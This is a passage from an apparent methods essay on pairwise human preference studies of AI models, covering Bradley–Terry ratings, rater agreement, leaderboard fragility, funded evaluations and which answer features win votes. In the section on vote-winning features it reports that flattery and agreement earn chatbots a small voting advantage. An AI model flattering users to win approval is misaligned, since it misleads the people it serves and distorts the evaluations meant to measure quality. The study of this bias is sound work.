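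Pairwise results are sometimes intransitive, meaning that no ranking of the systems fits them. Suppose a study uses equal numbers of coding tasks, letters and poems. On code, raters always rank A first, B second and C third. On letters the order is B, C, A, and on poems it is C, A, B. A then beats B on code and poems, B beats C on code and letters, and C beats A on letters and poems, each with a win rate of two-thirds.

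In this case an indirect comparison can be badly wrong. With C as the baseline, B wins 67% of the time and A wins 33%, so the Bradley–Terry model implies that B would beat A 80% of the time. B would actually win only 33% of the time. If raters compare all three pairs, the model gives the systems equal strengths and predicts an even split for each pair, which hides that each system is the best at something. Separate win rates for code, letters and poems would be far more useful than either ranking.

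Groups of raters can produce a cycle, just as groups of prompts can. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites the long-established result from voting theory that pooled choices can form a cycle even when each person's choices are perfectly consistent.

Strong cycles seem to be uncommon in human votes on AI. Lu and colleagues' six methods can be ranked so that each one beats every method below it. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses an early set of Chatbot Arena votes in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although no single order fitted all the results. Chance alone will produce some cases like this. If three systems are equally good and no pairing ends in a tie, the three results form a cycle one time in four.

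*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in the results of 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models no set of scores could explain. To allow for chance, the researchers compared this share with the share in simulated votes where the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right. It was 4.2% in the real votes and averaged 2.5% in the simulations. Fewer than 1% of the simulations produced a share as large as 4.2%, so the Bradley–Terry model is probably not quite correct. The 4.2% includes mild inconsistencies, such as an indirect prediction that is a few points off, so it is not the share of trios that form a cycle. The researchers also warn that pooling votes from different people and prompts can itself produce these patterns.

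Model judges can also be inconsistent on single prompts while producing consistent overall results. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare 20 models, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, and found no cycles in the overall win rates. On single prompts, its choices among three models were inconsistent about 4% to 8% of the time, most often when the models were similar. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was inconsistent more than 20% of the time. The ranking still changed somewhat with the choice of baseline, because even without a cycle, win rates against different baselines can imply different gaps between the same two models.

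These results support using a single ranking as a rough summary. Researchers who have tested every pair can check the ranking by comparing the model's predicted win rates with the observed ones.

### How DSArena ranks its models

A Bradley–Terry fit finds the strengths for each system that make the observed votes most probable. It gives more credit for beating a strong opponent, so it suits studies where systems were compared with different opponents. Sun and colleagues used it on 2,038 votes from 779 people, which covered all 66 pairs of the 12 models. They added a small penalty for extreme strengths, because a model that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite strength.

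They then converted the strengths to ratings that average 1,500, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Raw win rate | Rank from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,858 | 1,813–1,913 | 88.5% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,725 | 1,683–1,768 | 78.6% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,640 | 1,571–1,713 | 71.4% | 2 |
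| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,604 | 1,537–1,683 | 67.6% | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,481 | 1,448–1,519 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,465 | 1,395–1,528 | 45.3% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1,463 | 1,401–1,525 | 46.5% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,438 | 1,404–1,473 | 43.4% | 5 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1,411 | 1,373–1,444 | 38.1% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,400 | 1,361–1,434 | 38.9% | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,350 | 1,312–1,386 | 31.5% | 9 |
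| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,164 | 1,107–1,213 | 14.5% | 12 |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, which means it would win about 68% of their comparisons. The interval for the lead is 73 to 196 points, or a win rate of 60% to 76%. In two places the ratings reverse the order of the raw win rates. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 won slightly less often than Opus 4.6 but is rated two points higher, because the two faced different mixes of opponents. The gap is too small for either order to mean much.

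The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples individual votes rather than voters, so they are probably somewhat too narrow. The site also lets each user choose one of the two models before it adds an opponent and hides the names. If users choose models they think suit their data, those models are tested on more favourable tasks than if they were assigned at random.

DSArena has no tie button, so it needs no rule for ties. Huang and colleagues explain that Chatbot Arena counts each win or loss as two matches and each tie as one win and one loss. This has the same effect as giving each side half a win for a tie.

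Another option is to extend the model so that it predicts ties. In a version that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970,

chance of a tie = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

where ν measures how readily raters declare ties. With ν at 0.5, two equal systems tie 20% of the time, which is close to the 20.4% of ties among the 1.37 million Arena votes. If A is four times as strong as B, the model predicts 67% wins, 17% ties and 17% losses. Counting each of those ties as half a win gives A a 75% win rate, or odds of 3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, though this seldom changes the order of the systems.

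### Reporting tiers instead of places

The last column of the DSArena table ranks each model as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, which is one way to avoid overstating the precision. Claude Sonnet 5 could be second or third, because its interval ends at the same rounded value where GPT-5.6 Sol's begins. The four models from GPT-5.6 Terra to DeepSeek V4 Pro share fifth place. A claim that Terra "beat" Opus 4.8 would rest on a gap of 16 points, or a predicted win rate of about 52%.

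This rule is cautious, since two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash share second place, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 85 points. If the two ratings are treated as independent, the margin of error for that lead is roughly 83 points, so the lead is just significant. When a particular comparison matters, researchers should calculate an interval for the difference itself, as Sun and colleagues did for the top two.

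### Testing many pairs at once

Comparing every pair of six systems takes 15 tests. If all six were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The tests aren't independent, because each system appears in five of them, but the risk is still far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 15 tests each p-value must be below 0.0033. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 15, the next with 0.05 / 14 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

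A Bonferroni correction for 15 tests hardly matters for OmniVR, which won at least 87.5% of the time against every opponent, but it could matter for the closer pairs. For example, one older method, MambaOFR, beat another, Old Films, 55.4% of the time. Lu and colleagues don't give a margin of error for that pair, but one of their five-opponent averages has a margin of ±4.2 points, and a single pair's is probably at least as large. If the margin were ±4.2 points, the result would be significant without the correction. The correction would widen the margin to about ±6.3 points, and the result would no longer be significant.

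Researchers can avoid much of this loss by naming one or two main comparisons in advance. They can test those at the usual threshold, with a correction if there are two, and present the remaining pairs as exploratory.

Picking the best of several versions causes a related error. Suppose six versions of a system are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each gets 60 independent judgments. The highest of the six win rates will average about 58%. The best of VIVALDI's six versions did much better than that, but a best result of 58% would not show that any version beat the baseline. Estimating the chosen version's win rate from a fresh set of judgments removes the bias.

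### How a few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to delete from a leaderboard to change its top model. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

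In both deleted votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. A loss lowers a system's rating far more when the system was predicted to win 95% of the time than when the match was even, so one careless vote can outweigh several ordinary ones.

| Votes | Deletions needed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
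| Webdev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers with web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings are more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also includes only six models, and its top two were GPT-4 and Claude v1, not two versions of the same model. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close.

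Deleting the two most damaging votes is a worst case, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, which an interval for the difference would also have shown. But intervals don't remove the problem completely. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where, even with ranks based on intervals, deleting a small share of the votes cost one model its sole hold on first place.

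A small study can run a simple version of this check by removing each rater in turn and recalculating the ranking. If removing one rater changes the leader, the top systems belong in the same tier.

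## Would other raters, or a repeat, give the same result?

Leaving out one rater at a time shows how much a result depends on any one rater, but not what other people would have chosen or whether the same raters would choose the same way a month later. How often raters agree gives some indication, but agreement figures are easy to misread.

### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer about the same pair. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of outputs from systems A and B, with no ties. Both choose A in 45 pairs and both choose B in 25, so their raw agreement is 70%. They disagree on the other 30 pairs, and each rater chooses A in 15 of them.

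Some of that 70% is luck. Each rater chose A 60 times in all, so two people choosing at random with the same leaning would agree in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond luck, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters, who don't have to be the same people for every pair. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the agreement expected by chance gives 0.

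Kappa can change a lot even when raw agreement stays the same. Suppose both raters choose A in 65 of the 100 pairs and both choose B in 5. Raw agreement is still 70%, but each rater now chooses A 80 times, so chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.06. Kappa also depends on how the choices are labelled. If researchers randomise the sides and record "left" or "right" instead of A or B, each side gets about half the choices, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.40 in both examples. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the win rate and the labels used to calculate it.

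Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.525 for their panels of three, which they describe as moderate. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, found only 0.248 among 20 people who each judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. Much of the gap probably comes from the material. Chen and colleagues' raters mostly compared an interactive application with a chat answer, which are easy to tell apart, while Peng and colleagues' participants compared variants of one screen generated from the same description.

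Clear majorities can produce a kappa as low as 0.248. Raw agreement among the 20 people averaged 62.4%, about what would result if they split 15 to 5 on every pair of screens. A 15-to-5 split gives raw agreement of 60.5%, and a 16-to-4 split gives 66.3%.

### Why raters disagree

Low agreement has at least three possible causes. The raters may be careless, the outputs may be about equally good, or people may want different things. Kappa can be the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

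| Cause | When the same rater judges the pair again | On pairs with an obvious answer | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | The choice often changes | Some wrong answers | Better checks or other raters |
| Near-equal outputs | The choice often changes | Right answers | Report a near tie |
| Different tastes | The choice usually stays | Right answers | Report raters or groups separately |

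Peng and colleagues have good evidence that their participants' tastes differed. They picked the 106 pairs on which participants had split 10 to 10 or 11 to 9, and invited everyone back to explain their choices. Thirteen participants returned and kept 92.7% of their choices. That figure probably overstates their consistency, because they saw their original choices before deciding whether to change them.

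The raters' explanations are more persuasive evidence that their disagreements reflected taste. On one screen, for an upgrade offer, some people wanted a light background and others a dark one. On a Bible app, some liked decorative pictures and others wanted a plain, practical layout. People tended to keep these preferences from screen to screen. The researchers repeatedly divided the prompts into two halves and scored each person on each half by whether their explanations stressed readability or visual polish. The two sets of scores had a median correlation of 0.92. For light versus dark themes it was only 0.53, typically with just seven people who had said enough to be scored. A person can repeat a favourite phrase without choosing consistently, but the researchers also built a program that learned a new user's taste from eight comparisons, and 12 new users preferred the screens it selected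 to those based on general design guidelines. That would be hard to achieve if the disagreements were mostly noise.

Some of the disagreement also came from pairs that were close in quality. Participants sided with the majority 77.7% of the time when they called a screen "much better", compared with 66.9% when they called it "better". Agreement also varied by type of screen, and was 72% on forms but between 54% and 57% on login pages and media players.

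Two groups of raters with opposite preferences can produce the same 50% win rate and zero kappa as raters choosing at random. Suppose half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose B 80% of the time. A wins 50% overall. Two raters from the same group agree 68% of the time and two from different groups agree 32% of the time. The average is 50%, the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero.

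Calculating a win rate for each rater reveals the split. If everyone judges 30 pairs, a rater with no preference has about a 96% chance of choosing A between 10 and 20 times. Most raters in this example will choose it about 24 times or about 6 times. Three judgments per rater would be too few to show the two groups, which is a reason to give at least some raters a long list.

### What HUMAINE found about 23,707 people

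Prolific, a company that sells access to paid research participants, runs an ongoing study of how the general public in Britain and the United States compares chatbots. *The State of HUMAINE* covers the results to June 2026, with 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes from 23,707 people, or about two decisive votes per person. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about any subject that matters to them. They compare the two on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and ethics, and choose an overall winner.

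Prolific's researchers tried to predict raters' choices from the conversations. Using measures of length, structure, hedging and flattery, plus quality scores from an AI model, they predicted about 66% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They then had a model read both conversations and pick the winner, and also gave it the rater's past explanations, but accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. Features that another model had proposed after seeing people's choices made the predictions slightly worse.

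The remaining 34% could reflect preferences that the researchers don't know how to measure, or choices that people wouldn't repeat. Prolific plans to test this by giving the same people the same comparisons twice, but hasn't yet done so. If no predictor could do better than 66%, people would repeat their own choices only 55% to 66% of the time. The rate would be 55% if every choice were equally unreliable, and 66% if some choices were certain and the rest random. If people repeated 85% of their choices, the current predictors would be missing a great deal of stable preference.

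Prolific also sees support for the 66% limit in a separate analysis, in which a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in people's five answers. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things. A coin toss, for example, predicts 50% of choices but explains none of the variation. The 65% is better evidence that people form one overall impression that influences their other answers, as Hunt's gum chewers seem to have done.

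Prolific also says that people mostly agree on which answer is better once they commit to a winner. HUMAINE can't test this directly because each participant holds their own conversations. Normally no two people judge the same outputs, so the study can't measure the kind of agreement that Peng and colleagues reported.

In about 42% of the study's decisive votes, the winner led on almost every quality. In 41%, the winner led on some qualities and tied on the rest, and in 17%, people chose a model they had marked as worse on at least one. The 9,681 people who made two or more comparisons repeated the same pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. A person's earlier votes also helped predict whether they would call a tie, but not which model they would prefer. The share of ties in a small study may therefore depend heavily on who the raters are.

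According to Prolific's summary, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge. That figure is based on how much people wrote in an optional comment box, which is a narrow measure of judging. But demographic groups also hardly differed in the patterns described above.

Even so, countries ranked the models differently. DeepSeek's models and the flagship of Alibaba's Qwen family placed three to four ranks higher in the United States on average, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models placed three to four ranks higher in Britain. The two findings are compatible. Suppose 52% of Americans and 48% of Britons prefer model A to model B. Knowing a rater's country would let you predict their choice only 52% of the time, but A would lead in the United States and trail in Britain. In the middle of a leaderboard, where many models have similar scores, differences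 of that size can move a model several places. A small study gains little from using age or country to explain individual disagreements, but a narrow win among British raters may not hold among Americans.

Prolific has a commercial interest in some of these conclusions. Customers have more reason to pay for human judgments if software can't predict them. Prolific is also now collecting psychological profiles of its participants, which would be worth more if age and country explain little. It doesn't release the conversations, because it wants to keep developers from tuning their models to them, so outsiders can't try to beat the 66%. (The next section covers what HUMAINE found about length, flattery and substance.)

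### Trained writers and general readers

Raters' preferences can differ much more by training than by country. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading American graduate programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 of the writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared human passages with AI ones without knowing which was which. Both groups chose which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

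In one condition, the models worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on an author's complete works.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, instructions only | about 27% | about 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, instructions only | about 29% | about 51% |
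| Closer in style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

The approximate figures are converted from the published odds ratios. For the fine-tuned model, Chakrabarty and colleagues give both odds ratios and win rates, and the ratios match the squares of ordinary odds. For example, a ratio of 8.16 goes with a win rate of 74%, which is odds of about 2.86 to 1. The trained writers' ratio of 0.13 therefore converts to an AI win rate of about 27%, whereas treating it as ordinary odds would give about 12%.

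Trained writers and general readers had opposite preferences on the quality of prose written from instructions alone. A panel with one trained writer for every three general readers would have split almost evenly, and researchers might have concluded that people couldn't tell the difference.

The trained writers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 on quality compared with 0.08. Although 0.08 is little better than chance agreement by the usual rules of thumb, the general readers' overall preference for the AI prose was far too strong to be chance. A weak shared preference becomes clear when hundreds of people vote, so low agreement makes one rater's vote less informative but is little evidence against the average preference.

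High agreement among the trained writers doesn't show that their judgments were right. They had learned similar ideas about good prose, and they were judging machines that compete with them for work. The more strongly AI-detection software flagged a passage as machine-made, the fewer of their votes it won, but this pattern didn't appear among general readers. An excess of clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect. Some writers may have marked passages down because they recognised them as AI, and others may have disliked the style. The software mostly failed to flag the fine-tuned model's prose, and both groups preferred it.

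Researchers should choose raters who suit the claim they want to make. A publisher of popular fiction would learn more from the general readers, and a literary magazine from the trained writers. The groups sometimes agree, as experts and ordinary voters largely did on Chatbot Arena.

### Professionals judging professional work

Expertise also matters when an output can have errors that only a specialist would notice. For example, a contract can read smoothly and still contain a clause that no court would enforce.

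OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks from 44 occupations, based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. According to Gizmodo, other professionals from the same fields compared the AI's work with that of the person who wrote the task, without knowing which was which, and ranked the AI's version as better, as good or worse. The full collection has 30 tasks for each occupation, and OpenAI published five from each, or 220 in all.

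In September 2025 the best model on those 220 tasks was a competitor's, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). This measure counts ties in the AI's favour, so an even contest would score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, the score would be 55%.

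The overall figure also averages over large differences between kinds of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 14% of the time on tasks that called for plain text, 45% on spreadsheets, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slide presentations. Graders particularly liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, which plain text doesn't allow. That may explain part of the gap, although the tasks themselves also differed.

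Updated results put the best model at roughly 74% wins and ties, well past parity on this measure. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in October. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *GPT-6.2“拉”了，一个神鬼二象性的模型* (2026), OpenAI announced in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 6.2 percentage points over its predecessor on an internal second version of the test, covering consulting, finance and design. This gain can't be added to the 74% because it comes from a different test, and it is unclear whether professionals or a model judged the work.

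### Raters who hurry or ask a chatbot

Most small studies can't afford professionals in 44 occupations, so they hire people through a website. Chen and colleagues paid $16 an hour and accepted only people who had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with over 90% approved. An approval record shows that previous clients accepted someone's work, but clients may accept careless work. Paying per task rewards speed more directly than paying by the hour.

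Response times can catch the worst cases if the threshold suits the material. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, people took an average of 11 seconds to choose between two images. Peng and colleagues' participants needed 15 to 24 seconds for a pair of phone screens. Two 450-word passages take nearly four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a rater who chooses after 20 seconds can't have read both.

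Within reasonable limits, a quick answer isn't necessarily careless. Participants in the gaze study also reported how confident they were in each choice. Response time predicted whether a choice was confident with 58% accuracy, hardly better than the 55% from always guessing the more common answer. The number of times people looked from one image to the other was a better predictor, at 66%. Unsure participants switched between the images more often per second, which suggests they were paying attention.

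Random clicking makes two systems look more alike but doesn't favour either one, like an order effect in a study with randomised positions.

Raters who ask a chatbot which output is better are a worse problem, because the chatbot may favor one system. Suppose people like A and B equally, but a popular chatbot picks A 70% of the time and a quarter of the raters copy its choices. A's win rate rises from 50% to 55%. These raters also agree with each other unusually often, so they raise kappa while biasing the win rate, and they would pass most consistency checks.

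Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site used a language model when asked to summarise a text. The study took place in the early months of ChatGPT's popularity, and a model saves a lot of effort on a writing task. Choosing between two answers takes less effort, so raters have less reason to use a model, but a click leaves no text to check for signs of one. Asking raters to explain their choice in writing helps less than it used to, since a chatbot can write the explanation too.

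To check whether raters are using chatbots, researchers can compare each rater's choices with those of several common chatbots. In the model-judge studies, chatbots matched people's choices about 65% to 70% of the time, so a rater who matches one chatbot on 57 of 60 pairs warrants investigation, but not automatic removal. Supervised sessions are safer, and they are practical for a study with six raters.

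### What happens when someone repeats a study

A repeat can differ from the original by more than people tend to expect. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 independent judgments, and another team repeats the study with 100 new ones. Chance affects both results, so the second win rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A second result of 50% wouldn't refute the first study. It would be sensible to combine the two, which gives a win rate of 55% from 200 judgments.

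Researchers can also repeat a study in several ways. Showing the same outputs to new raters tests whether the result depends on who the raters are. Generating new outputs from the same prompts adds random variation in what the models produce, and writing new prompts tests whether the result extends to other requests. Commercial models change or disappear, so after a year or two researchers may only be able to show the old outputs to new raters, if the original team saved them.

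Researchers in natural language processing have systematically tried to repeat human evaluations through the ReproHum project and the ReproNLP shared exercises. Most of the studies they considered asked for ratings or other judgments of text, not only pairwise preferences. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) found that only 13% of the papers they examined were practical to reproduce and had enough information available, even after they wrote to the authors. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had selected, serious enough to make them doubt whether a repeat would be meaningful.

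When a study is repeated, the order of the systems can match the original more closely than the details do. Li, Lai and colleagues (2023) reran an evaluation of story continuations for ReproNLP and reported it in *Same Trends, Different Answers*. Their raters agreed with each other less than the original raters had, but the results followed the same pattern. One successful repeat can't establish how often this happens, especially after so many candidate studies had dropped out for lack of information.

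Image research had similar problems. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani et al., 2023) surveyed 37 papers and found that many used only automatic measures, while many others described their human evaluations too poorly for anyone to repeat them. The models in those papers are long obsolete, so the survey is now mainly useful as a history of reporting habits.

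### Studies that developers pay for

A developer that hires outside raters avoids judging its own system, but it usually still chooses the prompts, the competitors and the results it announces. Microsoft's evaluation of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 is a good example because readers can compare the full technical report with the publicity.

For the preference study in Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft hired Surge, a company that supplies raters to AI developers. The study used 1,276 English-language tasks. Experts wrote some of them, and others came from the logs of Microsoft's consumer Copilot chatbot, excluding requests that needed tools or image generation. Raters first marked problems in each response under five headings, such as factual accuracy and style, and used a search engine to check facts. They then gave an overall preference on a seven-point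 scale.

| Opponent | Won | Tied | Lost | Win rate without ties | Average preference, from −1.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 6% | 45% | 52% | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 5% | 52% | 45% | −0.07 ± 0.06 |

MAI-Thinking-1's lead over Sonnet is small. If each task had one judgment, a sign test on the wins and losses would give a p-value of about 0.14, so chance could explain the lead. If ±0.06 is a 95% interval, which Microsoft AI doesn't state, the interval around the average preference just excludes zero. Unlike the sign test, the average takes account of how strongly raters felt, which may be why it gives a slightly clearer result. The loss to Opus is harder to attribute to chance, with a p-value of about 0.001, again assuming one judgment per task. MAI-Thinking-1's advantage over Sonnet came from concision and style. The two were about equal on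 accuracy, completeness and following instructions.

Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), said that people preferred the model to Sonnet 4.6. It gave no percentages and omitted the model's loss to Opus 4.6 in the same evaluation, though it did mention that the model matched Opus on a coding test. Another company page, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes the model as "at parity" with Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. That page lists a different score on a mathematics test, so it may refer to another version of the model. But "preferred" and "at parity" could both describe a 52% win rate, so readers need the percentage.

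Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, calls the raters "independent". They didn't work for Microsoft, but Microsoft paid for the study. Surge has an interest too, because it advertises its evaluations as a way for leading labs to "prove" how their models compare with the best. None of this suggests that the raters were biased. Selection is a more likely problem, because a customer can run comparisons with several competitors and publicise only the ones it wins. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing the loss to Opus in its technical report, as OpenAI does for publishing a GDPval ranking with a competitor on top.

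Even the technical report gives no figure for agreement between raters, which Microsoft AI describes as strong. It also doesn't state how many people judged each task, how Microsoft AI assigned the positions, or what settings it used for Sonnet and Opus. Without these details, an outside team could run a similar study but couldn't tell whether a different result came from different raters or a different method.

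### What a report has to state

The most useful thing researchers can publish is a file with one row for each judgment, giving a code for the rater, the prompt, the two systems, their positions, the answer and the time taken. Readers can then recalculate the win rates, the intervals and the agreement for themselves. The report also has to state:

- the exact version, settings and date of each system, and how many attempts it had at each prompt
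- where the prompts came from and how the researchers selected them, with the prompts and outputs themselves if privacy and copyright allow
- the exact question, instructions and possible answers, and what the raters saw on the screen
- how the researchers hid the source and assigned positions, and who on the team knew the key
- how they recruited, trained and paid the raters, how many judged each pair, and how many they excluded and why
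- wins, losses and ties for every comparison they ran, including those their own system lost
- raw agreement as well as kappa, with the labels used to calculate it
- which parts of the analysis they fixed before seeing the votes
- who paid for the study, who chose the prompts and baselines, and who could have stopped publication

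## Does a preferred output have higher quality?

A report that includes every item on that list may show convincingly that people chose system A's answers 60% of the time. A preference study directly tests only whether people like A's answers more when they first see them. Readers may also take the result to mean that A's answers are better by a stated standard, such as being correct, complete or safe, or that people who use A end up better off, because they finish their work sooner or make wiser decisions. Whether the result supports either of these claims depends on what people reward when they vote and what they fail to notice.

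### Which features win votes

Longer answers did well in early studies. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS added answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry model. It measured differences in proportion to the answers' size, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much bigger gap than 520 against 500. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. Each unit of the scaled difference in length therefore multiplies an answer's odds of winning by about 1.28.

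Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar pattern in PRISM, a collection from late 2023 in which 1,396 people scored answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for the model that wrote them. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest link with the score. Answers one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher. The same increase in similarity to the prompt was associated with a score 3.7 points higher, and the same increase in the use of lists and headings with a score 1.9 points higher.

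HUMAINE, which covers chatbots up to June 2026, had different results. Prolific had an AI model score features of each conversation and calculated how much a lead of one standard deviation on each feature multiplied an answer's odds of winning. "Substance" means how far the answer achieved the user's goal. The last column converts the controlled odds into a win rate for a pair of answers that would otherwise split wins evenly.

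| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio with model strength controlled | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy (flattery and agreement) | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

A feature may be associated with winning because strong models have more of it, or because people reward it even when comparing the same two models. Controlling for model strength separates these explanations. For flattery, the odds ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.12 with the control. Prolific attributes the drop to weak models that happen to flatter, but flattery by weak models would seem to make the ratio lower without the control. The drop implies that models that flattered more also tended to win more, which is hard to reconcile with Prolific's remark that the models relying on flattery are near the bottom of its ranking. Whatever explains the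 drop, the 1.12 suggests a small but real reward for flattery.

Length helped in 2023 and 2024 but not in HUMAINE, perhaps partly because chatbots now write more. The median answer in PRISM had only 57 words, so an extra paragraph could easily add something useful. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, provide some evidence for this from about 137,000 decisive French-language votes on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Overall, a lead of one standard deviation in length went with 8% higher odds of winning. The figure was 45% when the answers were shorter than the site's median and 6% when they were longer. The measures may also differ, since an AI model that scores "verbosity" may be responding more to padding, which people dislike, than to the number of words.

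Formatting is harder to separate from length, because long answers tend to have more of it. On Compar:IA, a lead of one standard deviation in bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning when bold text was tested alone. The figure fell to 19% once the model included headings, lists, code blocks and emoji, and to 11% after Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language features. The effect of lists almost disappeared. Variety of vocabulary, which a reader can't see at a glance, had a stronger link with winning than bold text did, with 17% higher odds.

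The association between bold text and winning also varied with the length of the conversation. With all the features included, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3% higher odds after several. People who have seen a model handle a follow-up question may need visual cues less. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who continued may already have differed from those who stopped.

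Tone matters too. *Sentiment Control*, from Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, used an AI model to classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Cheerful models may also be better in other ways, so cheerfulness alone may not explain the 64%.

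### Adjusting for length and format

Researchers who suspect that a system is winning because of the length of its answers can try to control for length. The simplest method is matching, which keeps only pairs of similar length, such as those within 10% of each other. Matching is easy to explain but discards data. If 40 of 200 judgments remain, the margin of error grows from about ±7 percentage points to about ±15.

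Regression uses every pair. It adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(odds that A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + γ · (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

where γ measures how strongly length goes with winning. Suppose A wins 62% of the time, which is odds of 1.63, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's. If each standard deviation multiplies the odds by 1.28, the adjusted odds are 1.63 / 1.28, or 1.27. The model therefore predicts that A would win about 56% of the time if both systems wrote equally long answers.

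Both methods need some overlap. If every answer from A is 200 words longer than B's, matching leaves no pairs, and regression can't distinguish a preference for A from a preference for length. A large voting site can estimate γ from other models, but a study of two systems usually can't. Researchers could use a γ from elsewhere, but the estimates above range from slightly below zero to 0.25, so the answer would depend heavily on which one they chose.

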